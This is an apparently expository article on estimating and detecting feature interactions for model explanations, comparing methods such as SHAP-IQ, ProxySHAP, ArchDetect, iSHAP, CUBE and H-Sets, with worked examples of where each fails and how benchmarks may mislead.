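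In one comparison, Fumagalli and colleagues got more accurate scores by dropping the random part of SHAP-IQ and keeping only the subset sizes for which it had queried every subset. This shortened version is biased, but the bias caused less error than the noise from random sampling had. In their main tests, which used film reviews of 14 words, images with 14 regions and synthetic games with 30 features, SHAP-IQ clearly beat sampling feature orders. For Faith-Shap scores, a regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ on the film reviews but less accurate on the synthetic games.

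KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to estimate the Shapley interaction index. It approximates a coalition's value by adding the Shapley values of its members and subtracting half the index of every pair with exactly one feature in the coalition. In the running example, feature 3 alone is worth 0. Its Shapley value is 3.5, and subtracting half of 1.5, 1.5 and 5 gives an approximation of −0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pair indices solve a weighted least-squares problem of this kind. For larger sets, they conjecture the same, and their numerical checks agree.

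As in PolySHAP, each interaction adds an unknown to the regression, and Thies and colleagues consider the necessary query budgets impractical at higher orders.

Fitting only a few selected interactions would lower the number of unknowns, but the remaining coefficients would absorb the effects of the omitted interactions. This is why the pair {1,4} received a coefficient of 4.5 in the earlier PolySHAP example, although its features don't interact. SHAP-IQ can score a short list of interactions without this distortion, but shortening the list only reduces the arithmetic and doesn't make the remaining scores less noisy.

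### ProxySHAP: trees that select the interactions

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, fits boosted trees to the queried coalitions and calculates the trees' interaction scores exactly. ProxySHAP takes its scores from the trees, whereas OddSHAP uses trees only to choose regression terms.

Each leaf of a tree can be treated as a small game. The path to the leaf requires some features to be shown and others to be masked. The leaf pays its value $c$ to coalitions that meet these requirements and 0 to all others. Because interaction indices are linear, the index of a tree is the sum of the indices of its leaves. For the Shapley interaction index, the formula of Thies and colleagues simplifies to

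$$I_{\text{leaf}}(S)=c\,(-1)^u\,\frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}$$

if every feature in $S$ is on the path to the leaf, and to 0 otherwise. Here $u$ is the number of features in $S$ that the leaf requires to be masked. The path's remaining features consist of $a$ that must be shown and $b$ that must be masked.

Suppose one tree represents the term $3x_1x_2x_3$ by splitting on features 1, 2 and 3, with a value of 3 at the leaf where all three are shown. For the pair {1,2}, feature 3 is the only other feature on the path, so $a=1$ and $b=0$. The leaf contributes 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, which is the pair's exact index. A second tree represents $5x_3x_4$ by splitting on features 3 and 4. No path in either tree contains both 1 and 4, so the pair {1,4} scores zero without any calculation.

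A set of features can have a non-zero score only if all its features appear together on a path from the root to a leaf in at least one tree, which rules out most sets when there are many features. With the default 100 trees of depth 6, each tree has at most 64 leaves, and each path contains at most 15 pairs and 20 triples.

| Sets, for 1,776 features | All possible | Most that the trees can score |
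|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,576,200 | 96,000 |
| Triples | about 932 million | 128,000 |

Features can share a path in a tree without interacting. For example, a tree can represent the additive function $x_1+x_4$ by splitting on feature 1 and then on feature 4 in both branches. Its leaves have values of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their contributions to the score for {1,4} cancel exactly. If fitting sets the last leaf to 1.8 instead, the pair gets a false score of −0.2. A missed interaction is harder to notice than a false one, because an interaction that no tree has learned scores exactly zero, the same score as features that don't interact.

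Reading the scores from the leaves also avoids ProxySPEX's intermediate step of computing Fourier coefficients. A tree of depth $h$ can have up to $4^h$ coefficients, so ProxySPEX has to discard many of them. Thies and colleagues measured speedups from 2 to more than 10,000 times, depending on the dataset and the tree depth. The Fourier method was slightly faster only for triples in trees of depth 3 on some large datasets. The same trees can supply ten different indices, so comparing the Shapley interaction index with Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap needs no further model queries.

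### Correcting the error of the trees

To remove the lasting error of an imperfect proxy, ProxySHAP can use a correction from RegressionMSR, which had applied it to single-feature scores. If $\hat\nu$ is the game represented by the trees, linearity gives

$$I_\nu(S)=I_{\hat\nu}(S)+I_{\nu-\hat\nu}(S).$$

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from the trees. The second part is the score of the residual game, which is what the trees leave unexplained. ProxySHAP estimates this score with the SHAP-IQ formula. The residuals are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the estimate is less noisy.

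In the running example, suppose the trees capture everything except $3x_1x_2x_3$. Their score for {1,2} is 0, and the missing 1.5 has to come from the residual game. A single draw from the residual game has a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 23 without the trees. Averaging about 31 draws therefore reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, which would take 2,100 draws without the trees.

For larger interactions, the noise the correction adds can outweigh the bias it removes. Thies and colleagues prove bounds on the correction's variance for the Shapley interaction index with $d$ features and $m$ sampled coalitions. The bound grows with $\log d/m$ for single features and with $d^{\,k-1}/m$ for sets of $k\ge 2$ features. With 60 features, $d^{\,k-1}$ is 60 for pairs and 3,600 for triples.

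They tested the correction on 32 tabular datasets. For pairs, it helped in games with up to 90 features if the query budget was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse in games with more than 30 features, even with large budgets. They recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of queries is much larger than $d^{\,k-1}$. In their experiments, medium-sized games met the second condition only above 10,000 queries. For triples in a game with 40 features, $d^{\,k-1}$ is 1,600, and several times that many queries is probably still too few.

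The proof assumes that the coalitions used for the correction are independent of the trees. ProxySHAP reuses the coalitions it fitted the trees on, where the residuals are smaller than they would be on new coalitions. Splitting the coalitions into two sets would satisfy the assumption, but Thies and colleagues found that it made the scores less accurate, presumably because each step then had less data.

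The correction also undoes the selection, because the residual estimate is generally non-zero for every set. The corrected version therefore scores all the pairs or triples again, including those whose features never appear together in a tree. A compromise would be to correct only the sets that the trees select. This would keep the list short, but an interaction that the trees missed would still score zero.

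### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with five other estimators on 54 datasets with 12 to 1,776 features, explaining 30 predictions for each. They divided the squared error of the scores by the sum of the squared true scores. For games with up to 25 features, they calculated the true scores from all the coalitions. For most of the larger games, they calculated the true scores from the explained model, which was itself a set of boosted trees.

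ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets and budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. For triples, its tree version had lower error than every existing method in all comparisons. For pairs, KernelSHAP-IQ could still have lower error with large budgets in games with roughly 30 features, including Ionosphere (33 features), Soybean (35) and Students Dropout (36). KernelSHAP-IQ's regression has one unknown for each feature and each pair. Those three games have between 561 and 666 unknowns, so 10,000 queries provide at least 15 observations per unknown. With 1,776 features, the regression would have about 1.6 million unknowns.

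The tree settings made a large difference. For the datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth 3 were more accurate at every budget than the default 100 trees of depth 6. The shallower trees can't represent an interaction among more than three features, but they can cover many more interactions among three or fewer.

The comparison favours ProxySHAP in two ways. First, it gave ProxySPEX the same default trees, without the tuning that ProxySPEX normally uses. This isolates the effect of how each method reads the trees but doesn't show ProxySPEX at its best. Second, and more importantly, the models being explained are boosted trees in 24 of the 54 datasets, including all 20 with more than 35 features. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that this may help a tree-based proxy, but point to ProxySHAP's good results on neural networks and on synthetic games with 70 and 90 features.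 The neural networks among the 54 datasets have at most 35 features, so the accuracy of ProxySHAP's scores on large neural-network games remains mostly untested.

The closest test used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Thies and colleagues explained its scores for 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 patches and words in total. They had no true scores to compare against, so they ranked the features by each explanation, removed or inserted them in that order, and recorded how quickly the match score changed. The uncorrected trees did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression designed for this task. The correction did not improve the results and made the calculation about ten times slower, which fits the rule for games of this size.

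### The dispute over "bad" and "awful"

An accurate interaction score can still mislead a reader. Tsang and colleagues object that methods such as the Shapley-Taylor index present the strength of an interaction as if it were the group's contribution to the prediction. In their example, a negative film review, the index gives the pair "bad" and "awful" a positive score. A reader would reasonably think the explanation is wrong.

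The sign follows from the definition. If either word lowers the blank sentence's score from 0 to −1 and the second word changes nothing, the discrete derivative is

$$-1-(-1)-(-1)+0=1.$$

The two words do less damage together than the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction is positive.

ArchAttribute, the scoring half of the Archipelago framework, measures the joint effect instead. It shows only the features in the group $I$ and records how far the output moves from the baseline:

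$$\text{ArchAttribute}(I)=\nu(I)-\nu(\emptyset).$$

For "bad" and "awful" this gives −1, as a reader would expect. Computing it requires two model outputs for a group of any size, while the discrete derivative of a ten-feature set requires 1,024.

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchAttribute against human labels, using the same BERT and ResNet152 models as for ArchDetect. For phrases, they measured the correlation between each method's scores and human sentiment ratings. For single words, they used the weights of a simple linear model instead of human ratings. For images, they used AUC to measure how well the scores separated regions showing the predicted object from other regions. The table gives the results from their June 2020 preprint for the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores.

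| Method | Words, correlation | Phrases, correlation | Image regions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

The human labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, which is close to what ArchAttribute measures. A correct interaction index would do badly on this test whenever two words of the same sentiment overlap in their effect. Integrated Gradients has no interaction scores, yet it correlates with the phrase ratings much better than any of the three interaction measures. The estimates also seem to have been poor. For a single word, the Shapley interaction index is the Shapley value, and a correlation of 0.168 is surprisingly low for that. The comparison shows that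 people shouldn't read interaction indices as sentiment, but it doesn't show that the indices measure interactions poorly.

ArchAttribute measures what a group of features contributes on its own, while an interaction index measures how much the group's joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. In the example, "bad" and "awful" contribute −1 each and their interaction contributes 1, so the two words together contribute −1.

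Fumagalli and colleagues interpret a positive interaction as useful joint information and a negative one as redundancy. This works for features that raise the output, but when two features lower it, redundancy makes their interaction positive, as it does here. Readers who see only the interaction score can't tell which case applies, which is a good argument for showing the separate effects too.

### What a missed interaction does to the total

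Tsang and colleagues prove that the ArchAttribute scores of all groups and remaining single features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The proof requires that no interaction crosses from one group to another, so it depends on the detector having found every interaction.

In the running example, the prediction is 12 above the baseline. Suppose the detector finds only {3,4}. ArchAttribute gives this pair 6, feature 1 gets 2 and feature 2 gets 1. The parts add up to 9, and the missing 3 is the undetected interaction among features 1, 2 and 3. Detecting one more pair doesn't help:

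| Detected pairs | Groups and scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | {1}: 2, {2}: 1, {3}: 0, {4}: 1 | 4 |
| {3,4} | {3,4}: 6, {1}: 2, {2}: 1 | 9 |
| {3,4} and {1,2} | {3,4}: 6, {1,2}: 3 | 9 |
| {3,4} and {1,3} | {1,3,4}: 8, {2}: 1 | 9 |
| All four interacting pairs | {1,2,3,4}: 12 | 12 |

The total is right only in the last row, where merging has put every feature into one group and the explanation no longer distinguishes between them.

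The same omission has a different effect on explanations built from Shapley values. A common way to make the scores add up is to subtract half of each reported pair's index from the Shapley values of its two features. If {3,4} is the only reported pair, it scores 5 and features 1 to 4 score 3, 2, 1 and 1. The scores add up to 12, as they would whichever pairs we reported. The undetected interaction among features 1, 2 and 3 is still counted, because it contributes 1 to each of their scores.

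A correct total is therefore no evidence that a Shapley-based explanation includes the right interactions. With ArchAttribute, a gap between the total and the prediction reveals a missed interaction, and checking for a gap needs no further queries. However, there can be missed interactions even without a gap, because two with opposite signs can cancel.

### Choosing groups with a statistical test

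Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken use this gap to choose the groups. Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups that don't overlap, as Archipelago does, but it can leave interacting features apart if joining them improves the total too little. With $\nu(\emptyset)=0$, it looks for the partition $\Pi$ that minimises

$$\Big(\nu(D)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}\nu(S)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}.$$

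The first part is the squared gap between the prediction and the sum of the groups' ArchAttribute scores. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ for every pair of features in the same group, because otherwise a single group containing every feature would always be a perfect solution.

In the running example, grouping only features 3 and 4 leaves a gap of 3 and puts one pair in a group, so the objective is $9+\lambda$. Putting all four features in one group leaves no gap but includes six pairs, so the objective is $6\lambda$. Keeping all the features separate gives $(12-4)^2=64$. The best partition is a single group if $\lambda$ is below 1.8, the pair {3,4} with the other two features separate if $\lambda$ is between 1.8 and 55, and four separate features if $\lambda$ is above 55. The right value of $\lambda$, like ArchDetect's scores, depends on the units of the model's output.

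Ten features already have 115,975 possible partitions, so iSHAP first narrows the search:

1. For every pair, it calculates the discrete derivative in a sample of contexts. A t-test then checks whether the average differs from zero.
2. It draws a graph that connects each pair with a significant result.
3. It considers only groups whose features are linked by a path in this graph. An exact search tries all such partitions, while a faster greedy search starts with single features and repeatedly merges the two groups that improve the objective most.

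Because the test uses the average, it would normally find no interaction in the three-way majority vote, where positive and negative effects cancel. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that iSHAP can wrongly separate features in such cases.

The objective can also fail when the test succeeds. In the game $3x_1x_2-3x_3x_4$, the test would find both interacting pairs. But the prediction is 0, and each of the four features contributes 0 on its own, so these contributions already add up to the prediction. The method would therefore report four single features and no interactions.

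After choosing the groups, iSHAP treats each one as a single player and calculates its Shapley value. For the groups {3,4}, {1} and {2}, these values are 7, 3 and 2, which add up to 12. iSHAP separately reports the interaction in each group, defined as $\nu(S)$ minus the values of its features on their own. For {3,4}, this is 6 − 0 − 1 = 5.

Xu and colleagues show the benefit of reporting features' separate effects alongside their interaction, using a random forest trained on 1,540 hospital patients with Covid-19. For a 55-year-old patient with hypertension and diabetes, ordinary Shapley values count hypertension as raising the chance of survival by 7.1 percentage points, although it is a known risk factor. The iSHAP explanation groups age, hypertension and diabetes, and attributes 10.2 points to the three features separately and 18.6 to their interaction. Xu and colleagues interpret this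 to mean that the two conditions are less dangerous at 55 than for the average patient in the data, who is much older.

The iSHAP paper also tested how well each explanation predicts the model's output on new inputs. Each new input took every feature at random from one of two explained data points, and the prediction was the sum of the matching scores. On a credit dataset, iSHAP explained about 90% of the variation in the model's output, compared with 60% to 70% for SHAP, LIME and the method that scores all subsets. On synthetic functions with known groups, iSHAP recovered the groups more accurately than the method that scores all subsets, and removing the pairwise test made iSHAP's results worse.

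iSHAP's exact search handled up to 32 features within an hour, and its greedy search scaled to hundreds. Each feature can belong to only one group, so iSHAP cannot report overlapping interactions such as {1,2,3} and {3,4} separately, even with a perfect interaction test. Xu and colleagues plan to allow overlapping groups in future work.

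## How reliable the detection is

A detector can miss an interaction because it never tests the right context, or report one that exists only for inputs that never occur. Some of these errors are easy to produce in small examples, which can show how to prevent them.

### A rule that ArchDetect misses

Consider a game with six features whose value is 60 when features 1, 2 and 3 are on show and features 4, 5 and 6 are masked. Every other coalition has a value of 0:

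$$\nu = 60\,x_1x_2x_3(1-x_4)(1-x_5)(1-x_6).$$

ArchDetect gives all 15 pairs a score of 0. It queries 44 of the 64 coalitions, those with at most two features visible or at most two masked. The only coalition with a non-zero value has three visible and three masked, so all 44 outputs are 0 and the game looks constant.

Every pair interacts. Each pair has 16 contexts, and its discrete derivative is 60 or −60 in one of them and 0 in the rest. The mean squared derivative is therefore $60^2/16 = 225$ for every pair.

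The game breaks Tsang and colleagues' assumption that a mixed interaction has at most three features, because this one has six. ArchAttribute's total doesn't reveal the mistake, because each feature scores 0 on its own and the difference between the prediction and the baseline is also 0.

The Shapley values are small. Feature 1 contributes 60 only if it comes after features 2 and 3 and before the other three, which is true of one in 60 orderings, so its Shapley value is +1. Features 2 and 3 also get +1, and features 4, 5 and 6 get −1 each. Missing this rule as a helper term therefore reduces accuracy only somewhat, but an explanation without it omits the model's only rule.

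ArchDetect fails in the same way on a counterexample from the published reviews of Tsang and colleagues' paper. The function returns 1 if exactly five of ten features are on, and 0 otherwise. ArchDetect never evaluates a coalition with five features on, so it scores all 45 pairs 0, although each pair's mean squared difference is 1.53. The Shapley values are also all 0, because the features are interchangeable and the total to divide is 0.

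Another reviewer asked about "not a very good movie", where "very" and "good" interact differently without "not". ArchDetect handles this case better because it tests the two words once with all the other words blank, including "not", and once with all of them present.

Adding random contexts helps the detector find interactions in the six-feature rule. For each context, the detector starts from a random coalition and switches each feature and each pair of features. It finds at least one interacting pair if the coalition differs from {1,2,3} in at most two of the six features, which has a 34% probability (22/64). Ten random starts raise this probability to 98.5%, and have about a 70% chance of finding enough pairs to merge all six features into one group. In a game with 60 features, ten starts take up to 18,310 queries, nearly the whole budget of 20,000.

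A proxy model needs far fewer queries here. One in 64 random coalitions triggers the rule, so a sample of 2,000 contains about 31 examples. The rule also gives a decision tree a signal to split on, since the average output is 1.875 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent.

### Baseline, output scale and threshold

ArchDetect may not find the same interactions in an image if the baseline changes from all black to all white, a question one reviewer raised. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two regions and outputs the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. Both regions are grey, with a brightness of 0.5. With a black baseline (brightness 0), the sum is never more than 1, so the output is always zero and ArchDetect finds no interaction. With a white baseline (brightness 1), the output is 0.5 when both regions are white and zero when either is grey, so ArchDetect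 finds an interaction.

| Baseline | Both shown | One shown | Neither shown | Discrete derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the black baseline, the sum never reaches 1.5, so the two regions appear not to interact. If the interactions are for display, one remedy is to repeat the detection with several baselines and mark the pairs that score highly with all of them, which requires a full set of queries for each baseline. Helper terms don't need this because they should fit the game whose Shapley values the user wants. Their detection should therefore use the same baseline as the regression.

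The scale of the output matters in a similar way. A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, and then converts it to a probability. Suppose two features each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. With neither feature, each one alone, and both together, the logits are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, with a discrete derivative of −0.28. If other features have already raised the logit to 6, the derivative on the probability scale is only −0.002. ArchDetect would therefore report an interaction in the first context and almost none in the second, although the two features' effects on the logit simply add in both.

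Tsang and colleagues apply ArchDetect to the logit. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) also use the logit when they compute the H-statistic in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. With more than two classes, they take the logarithm of each class's probability and subtract the average logarithm over all classes. The logit seems the better default for learning how a model combines its inputs. But someone who has to explain a probability needs interactions on the probability scale, including those created by converting logits to probabilities.

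Neither choice determines how large a score has to be. Two reviewers raised this about ArchDetect, and the meta-review of Tsang and colleagues' paper lists a discussion of thresholds among the requested additions. The older H-statistic has the same problem. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banking, notes that the statistic's distribution is unknown, so there are no critical values. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that there are no guidelines for calling an interaction weak, moderate or strong. The existing test requires refitting the model without the interactions, which isn't always feasible for a complex model.

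The t-test that Xu and colleagues use in iSHAP replaces the threshold on the score with a significance level. In a game with a fixed baseline, two features that don't interact have a derivative of exactly zero in every context, so the test can't flag them by chance. But with enough data, it can flag a tiny interaction. A pair whose derivative averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a t-value of 1 after 100 contexts and 3.2 after 1,000, although the interaction is no stronger. A realistic model probably has some interaction between almost any two features, so a minimum interaction size is still necessary.

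### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Measures based on partial dependence can go badly wrong when features are correlated. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from fever and cough. Every patient in the data has either both symptoms or neither, so the model has learned nothing reliable about patients with only one:

| Symptoms | Predicted risk | Patients in the data |
|---|---|---|
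| Neither | 0 | Yes |
| Only one | 100 | None |
| Both | 10 | Yes |

$H^2$ is exactly 0 if half the patients have both symptoms and 231 if 90% do, even though the model and its predictions for every real patient are the same in both cases.

The partial dependence for "no fever" averages the model's output over all patients' values for cough. When 90% of patients cough, this average is 90, mostly from combinations of symptoms that no patient has. For "fever" the average is 19, and the figures for cough are the same. The two separate effects add up to a drop of 142 in the risk from having both symptoms, but the joint partial dependence rises by 10. The statistic divides the squared discrepancy, $152^2$, by $10^2$.

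The H-statistic is unreliable when features are highly correlated, which *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* attributes to this kind of extrapolation. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* notes that the statistic can exceed 1, although it is supposed to be a share of variance.

Inglis and colleagues drop the denominator and take the square root of the average squared discrepancy. This avoids the problem with tiny denominators and puts the result in the units of the prediction. They acknowledge that correlated features can still produce large values. In the fever example, their version gives 46 points of risk when 90% of patients have both symptoms.

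The paper's main example may have this problem. It uses a random forest trained on data from 777 American colleges to predict the number of new students. The numbers of applications, acceptances and full-time undergraduates were important and seemed to interact with one another. All three grow with the size of the college, so they must be strongly correlated. Their high interaction scores might reflect real interactions in the forest, extrapolation, or both.

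Changing the measure can help when correlation isn't the cause of a wrong ranking. In the simulation where the H-statistic ranked two pairs of irrelevant features highest, *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* also tried a statistic based on how much one feature's importance varies with the value of the other. This statistic ranked the truly interacting pair first.

Tsang and colleagues' random masking separates correlated features by deliberately creating unrealistic inputs. For a patient with both symptoms and a symptom-free baseline, the four outputs are 0, 100, 100 and 10, so the discrete derivative is −190. This interaction is in the model, but no patient in the data would trigger it.

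With 90% of patients having both symptoms, conditional filling gives a value of 9 when neither symptom is revealed and 10 otherwise, so the derivative is −1 rather than −190. This describes the model's behaviour on realistic patients, but conditional filling can also produce false interactions in an additive model, as explained earlier. Someone debugging the model may want the −190, because it shows what would happen if a patient with only a fever came in, but it would be a poor explanation to give a patient.

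In their paper on *CUBE*, a method for estimating interactions between pairs of features, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend documenting how the masked inputs were made, checking whether they are meaningful, and repeating the analysis with other relevant baselines. These checks can't correct the scores, but they can show which scores depend on meaningless inputs.

### Where proxy models fail

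Tree proxies can miss a pure parity, in which every smaller set of features has a Fourier coefficient of zero. For example, if a game's value is 1 when an even number of features 1, 2 and 3 are present and −1 when the number is odd, its only non-zero Fourier coefficient belongs to {1,2,3}.

A tree gains nothing from splitting on only one or two of these features, so chance decides its first two splits. With 60 features, the probability that those splits use two of these features is 1 in 590. A deep tree with many branches gets more attempts, but each branch has fewer coalitions to learn from.

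The triple affects the Shapley values, which are −2/3 for each of the three features. Including it would improve OddSHAP's estimates, but OddSHAP would probably never detect it.

ArchDetect finds all three pairwise interactions in the parity game. The discrete derivative of each pair is 4 or −4 in every context, so each pair scores 16 and merging puts the features in one group. Trees usually can't learn the parity, but they can learn the six-feature rule that ArchDetect misses.

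Whether heredity fails on a parity of three features depends on the score. Each feature's average effect is zero, so screening by average effects would discard all three. But each feature's squared derivative is 4 in every context, so Sparse Interaction Additive Networks, which use squared scores, would keep the three features, then the pairs, and finally the triple. SPEX would also find the triple.

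Pure parities are probably rare in practice. Butler and colleagues' evidence that large Fourier coefficients come in hierarchies supports this, but it comes from only two fairly small models.

Tree proxies may have an advantage in benchmarks on tree models, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge, because the model's splits carry over to the game. Suppose the explained model splits on whether a patient is under 40. In a game with a fixed baseline, this split makes no difference if the patient's actual age and the baseline age fall on the same side. If they fall on opposite sides, it becomes a split on whether the model is given the patient's actual age. Boosted trees of depth 6 can therefore exactly represent the game for a boosted tree model of depth 6. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, so results on tree models may overstate how well the same detector works on a network.

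Selecting and scoring interactions on the same queries causes another kind of error. With 60 features there are 34,220 triples. If none has any effect but each estimate has a normally distributed sampling error, the largest estimate will typically be more than four standard errors from zero. Anyone who picks this triple and tests it on the same data will find it highly significant.

When the selected pairs serve only as helper terms, this wastes places in the regression but leaves no lasting bias in the Shapley values. When their scores are reported, the result is a false finding, which fresh queries would catch. Estimating the average derivative of each of 20 selected pairs in 25 new random contexts takes 2,000 queries in total, a tenth of the 20,000 budget. Thies and colleagues found that splitting the queries made ProxySHAP's scores less accurate, but they split them to correct every score,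 which is a much larger task than checking a short list before reporting it.

### Tests against known interactions

The clearest way to evaluate a detector is to run it on a function whose interactions are known. ArchDetect scored perfectly on such a test, but all four test functions satisfy the assumption about mixed interactions. Including the six-feature rule as a fifth function would have made the test more useful.

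The iSHAP test has a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues generated random functions in which every feature belongs to exactly one interacting group, which is also the only structure that iSHAP can report. They scored whole groups with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported groups that are right with the share of true groups found. A method that reports age, sex and weight gets no credit if the true group also includes height, so they also scored the pairs within groups. This incomplete answer contains three of the six true pairs and no false ones, for an F1 score of 0.67. The whole-group scores fell as the number of features grew, so the pairwise score is a fairer measure for larger inputs.

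In the CUBE paper, Kim and colleagues test how accurate the interaction scores are, rather than whether a detector selects the right list. They compare estimates of pairwise Banzhaf interactions with the exact values. A pair's Banzhaf interaction is its discrete derivative averaged over all contexts with equal weight, which equals four times its Fourier coefficient.

CUBE queries coalitions in a balanced pattern, each together with its complement, so constants and all odd-order terms cancel out of the pair estimates. Aliasing remains because some even-order terms can't be separated using this pattern, so the coefficient of one set contaminates the estimate for another. CUBE randomises the pattern so that these errors cancel on average, but they don't cancel in a single run.

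Two small tests show why an average error can mislead:

- **Same low-order effects, different errors.** Both functions have 12 features and a coefficient of 1 for the pair {1,2}. One also has a coefficient of 1 for {1,2,3,4}, and the other has it for {1,3,4,5}. With 64 queries, the estimate for {1,2} is always exact in the first function. In the second, the larger set leaks into it in one run out of 29 and changes the estimate to 0 or 2.
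- **Same mean squared error, different signs.** The pair {1,2} has a coefficient of 0.8. In one function, a single other pair has a coefficient of 1. In the other, 45 pairs share the same total squared size. The mean squared error for {1,2} is 1/29 in both. In the first function the estimate has the wrong sign in one run out of 58, and in the second it never does.

A low average error isn't enough when scores are displayed, because each score must also have the right sign. Repeating the estimate with a new random pattern would reveal many of the sign errors.

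Kim and colleagues also compared CUBE with five other estimators on three tabular datasets, using boosted trees and neural networks for each. They explained ten predictions per model, with 20 random runs at every budget. The models were small enough to query every coalition, so they could compute the exact interactions.

| Dataset | Features | Coalitions | Largest budget | Queries ArchDetect would need |
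|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 256 | 128 | 74 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 134 |
| Adult income | 14 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 212 |

ProxySPEX had lower errors than CUBE at several of the small budgets, especially on Adult, but improved more slowly as the budget grew, and CUBE overtook it on Wine. Faith-Banzhaf-2, a regression with terms for all single features and pairs, had high errors at small budgets and then improved sharply, probably once it had enough queries to determine its 37, 67 or 106 coefficients. It had the lowest average error at the largest budget for every dataset and model. CUBE was generally more accurate than SHAP-IQ and two other sampling methods.

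This comparison supports using a proxy when queries are scarce and a full regression when they are plentiful. However, it covers only small inputs, with so few features that no detector is needed to shorten the list of pairs. On two of the datasets, the largest budgets include half of all the coalitions. Kim and colleagues didn't include ArchDetect, although the budgets were large enough to run it.

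### Faithfulness scores and H-Sets

Nobody knows the true interactions in a large image classifier, so researchers use faithfulness scores instead. To compute one, they hide the features an explanation ranks as most important and record how much the model's output or accuracy drops. *H-Sets* (2026) uses such a score to compare its own method with Archipelago.

H-Sets starts from one important pixel in a region and adds the pixels whose mixed second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. It then uses gradients to score each group. The test used 1,000 correctly classified images and four networks on each of two datasets, ImageNet and a collection of bird photographs called CUB. Its metric, ROAD, replaces the most important pixels with noisy values estimated from their neighbours and measures the drop in accuracy. A larger drop is better. The comparison includes Integrated Gradients,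 which scores each pixel separately.

| Images | Network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| CUB | VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| CUB | ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CUB | DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
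| CUB | MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

H-Sets performed better than Archipelago in all eight cases. On the bird photographs, Archipelago also performed worse than Integrated Gradients with every network, even though Integrated Gradients detects no interactions. These results suggest that Archipelago is poor at highlighting important pixels, but they are weak evidence about its detector, ArchDetect, because H-Sets changes both the detector and the scoring method, and works with pixels whereas Archipelago colours whole regions. The comparison was also made by the developers of H-Sets.

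The paper's other experiments suggest that detection has little influence on the score. ROAD stayed between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend, as the interaction threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Choosing the starting pixels at random lowered ROAD in all eight cases, for example from 0.26 to 0.17 for ResNet101 on ImageNet. H-Sets normally takes its starting pixels from Integrated Gradients, so part of its success comes from a method that scores pixels one at a time.

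The definition of an interaction in *H-Sets* also excludes negative interactions, because it requires the second derivative itself, not its absolute value, to exceed the threshold. Two parts of an image that make each other redundant have a negative interaction, so the method as defined would never use that interaction to group them. This omission wouldn't lower a faithfulness score, because hiding both parts can still reduce the accuracy.

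A reviewer of Tsang and colleagues' paper proposed a better experiment, which would keep ArchAttribute but replace ArchDetect with another detector, so that any change in the results would come from the detection. Tsang and colleagues agreed to do this, and the reviewer later welcomed their decision. Another reviewer objected to using human labels as a standard, since a model may reach its prediction for reasons a person wouldn't use, in which case an explanation that disagrees with the labels may be the accurate one.

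### The model and the world

Even perfect detection identifies interactions only in the model. Suppose again that every patient has both fever and cough or neither, and that the true risk is 80 with both and 0 with neither. One model predicts $80\,x_1x_2$ and another predicts $40\,x_1+40\,x_2$. They agree on every patient in the data, so no accuracy test on such patients can distinguish them. With a symptom-free baseline, the interaction is 80 in the first model and 0 in the second. Each value is correct for its model, but neither shows whether the two symptoms interact in the body.

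Xu and colleagues warn that their explanations are not causal claims about the process that generated the data. In their Covid-19 example, the positive interaction between age 55, hypertension and diabetes shows how the random forest reached its prediction for one patient, but it isn't evidence that the two conditions are harmless in middle age. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating an interaction as a causal relationship or as proof that a model is fair.

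Comparing the interactions in several kinds of model trained on the same data is a useful check. Inglis and colleagues designed their heatmaps partly for this, and use them to compare a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model. An interaction that appears in only one of two equally accurate models probably reflects how that model fills gaps in the data. One that appears in both is a better candidate for further study, although both models may have learned it from the same bias in the data. Testing whether the interaction exists outside the models requires new observations of cases where only one of the features is present, or an experiment that changes the features separately.
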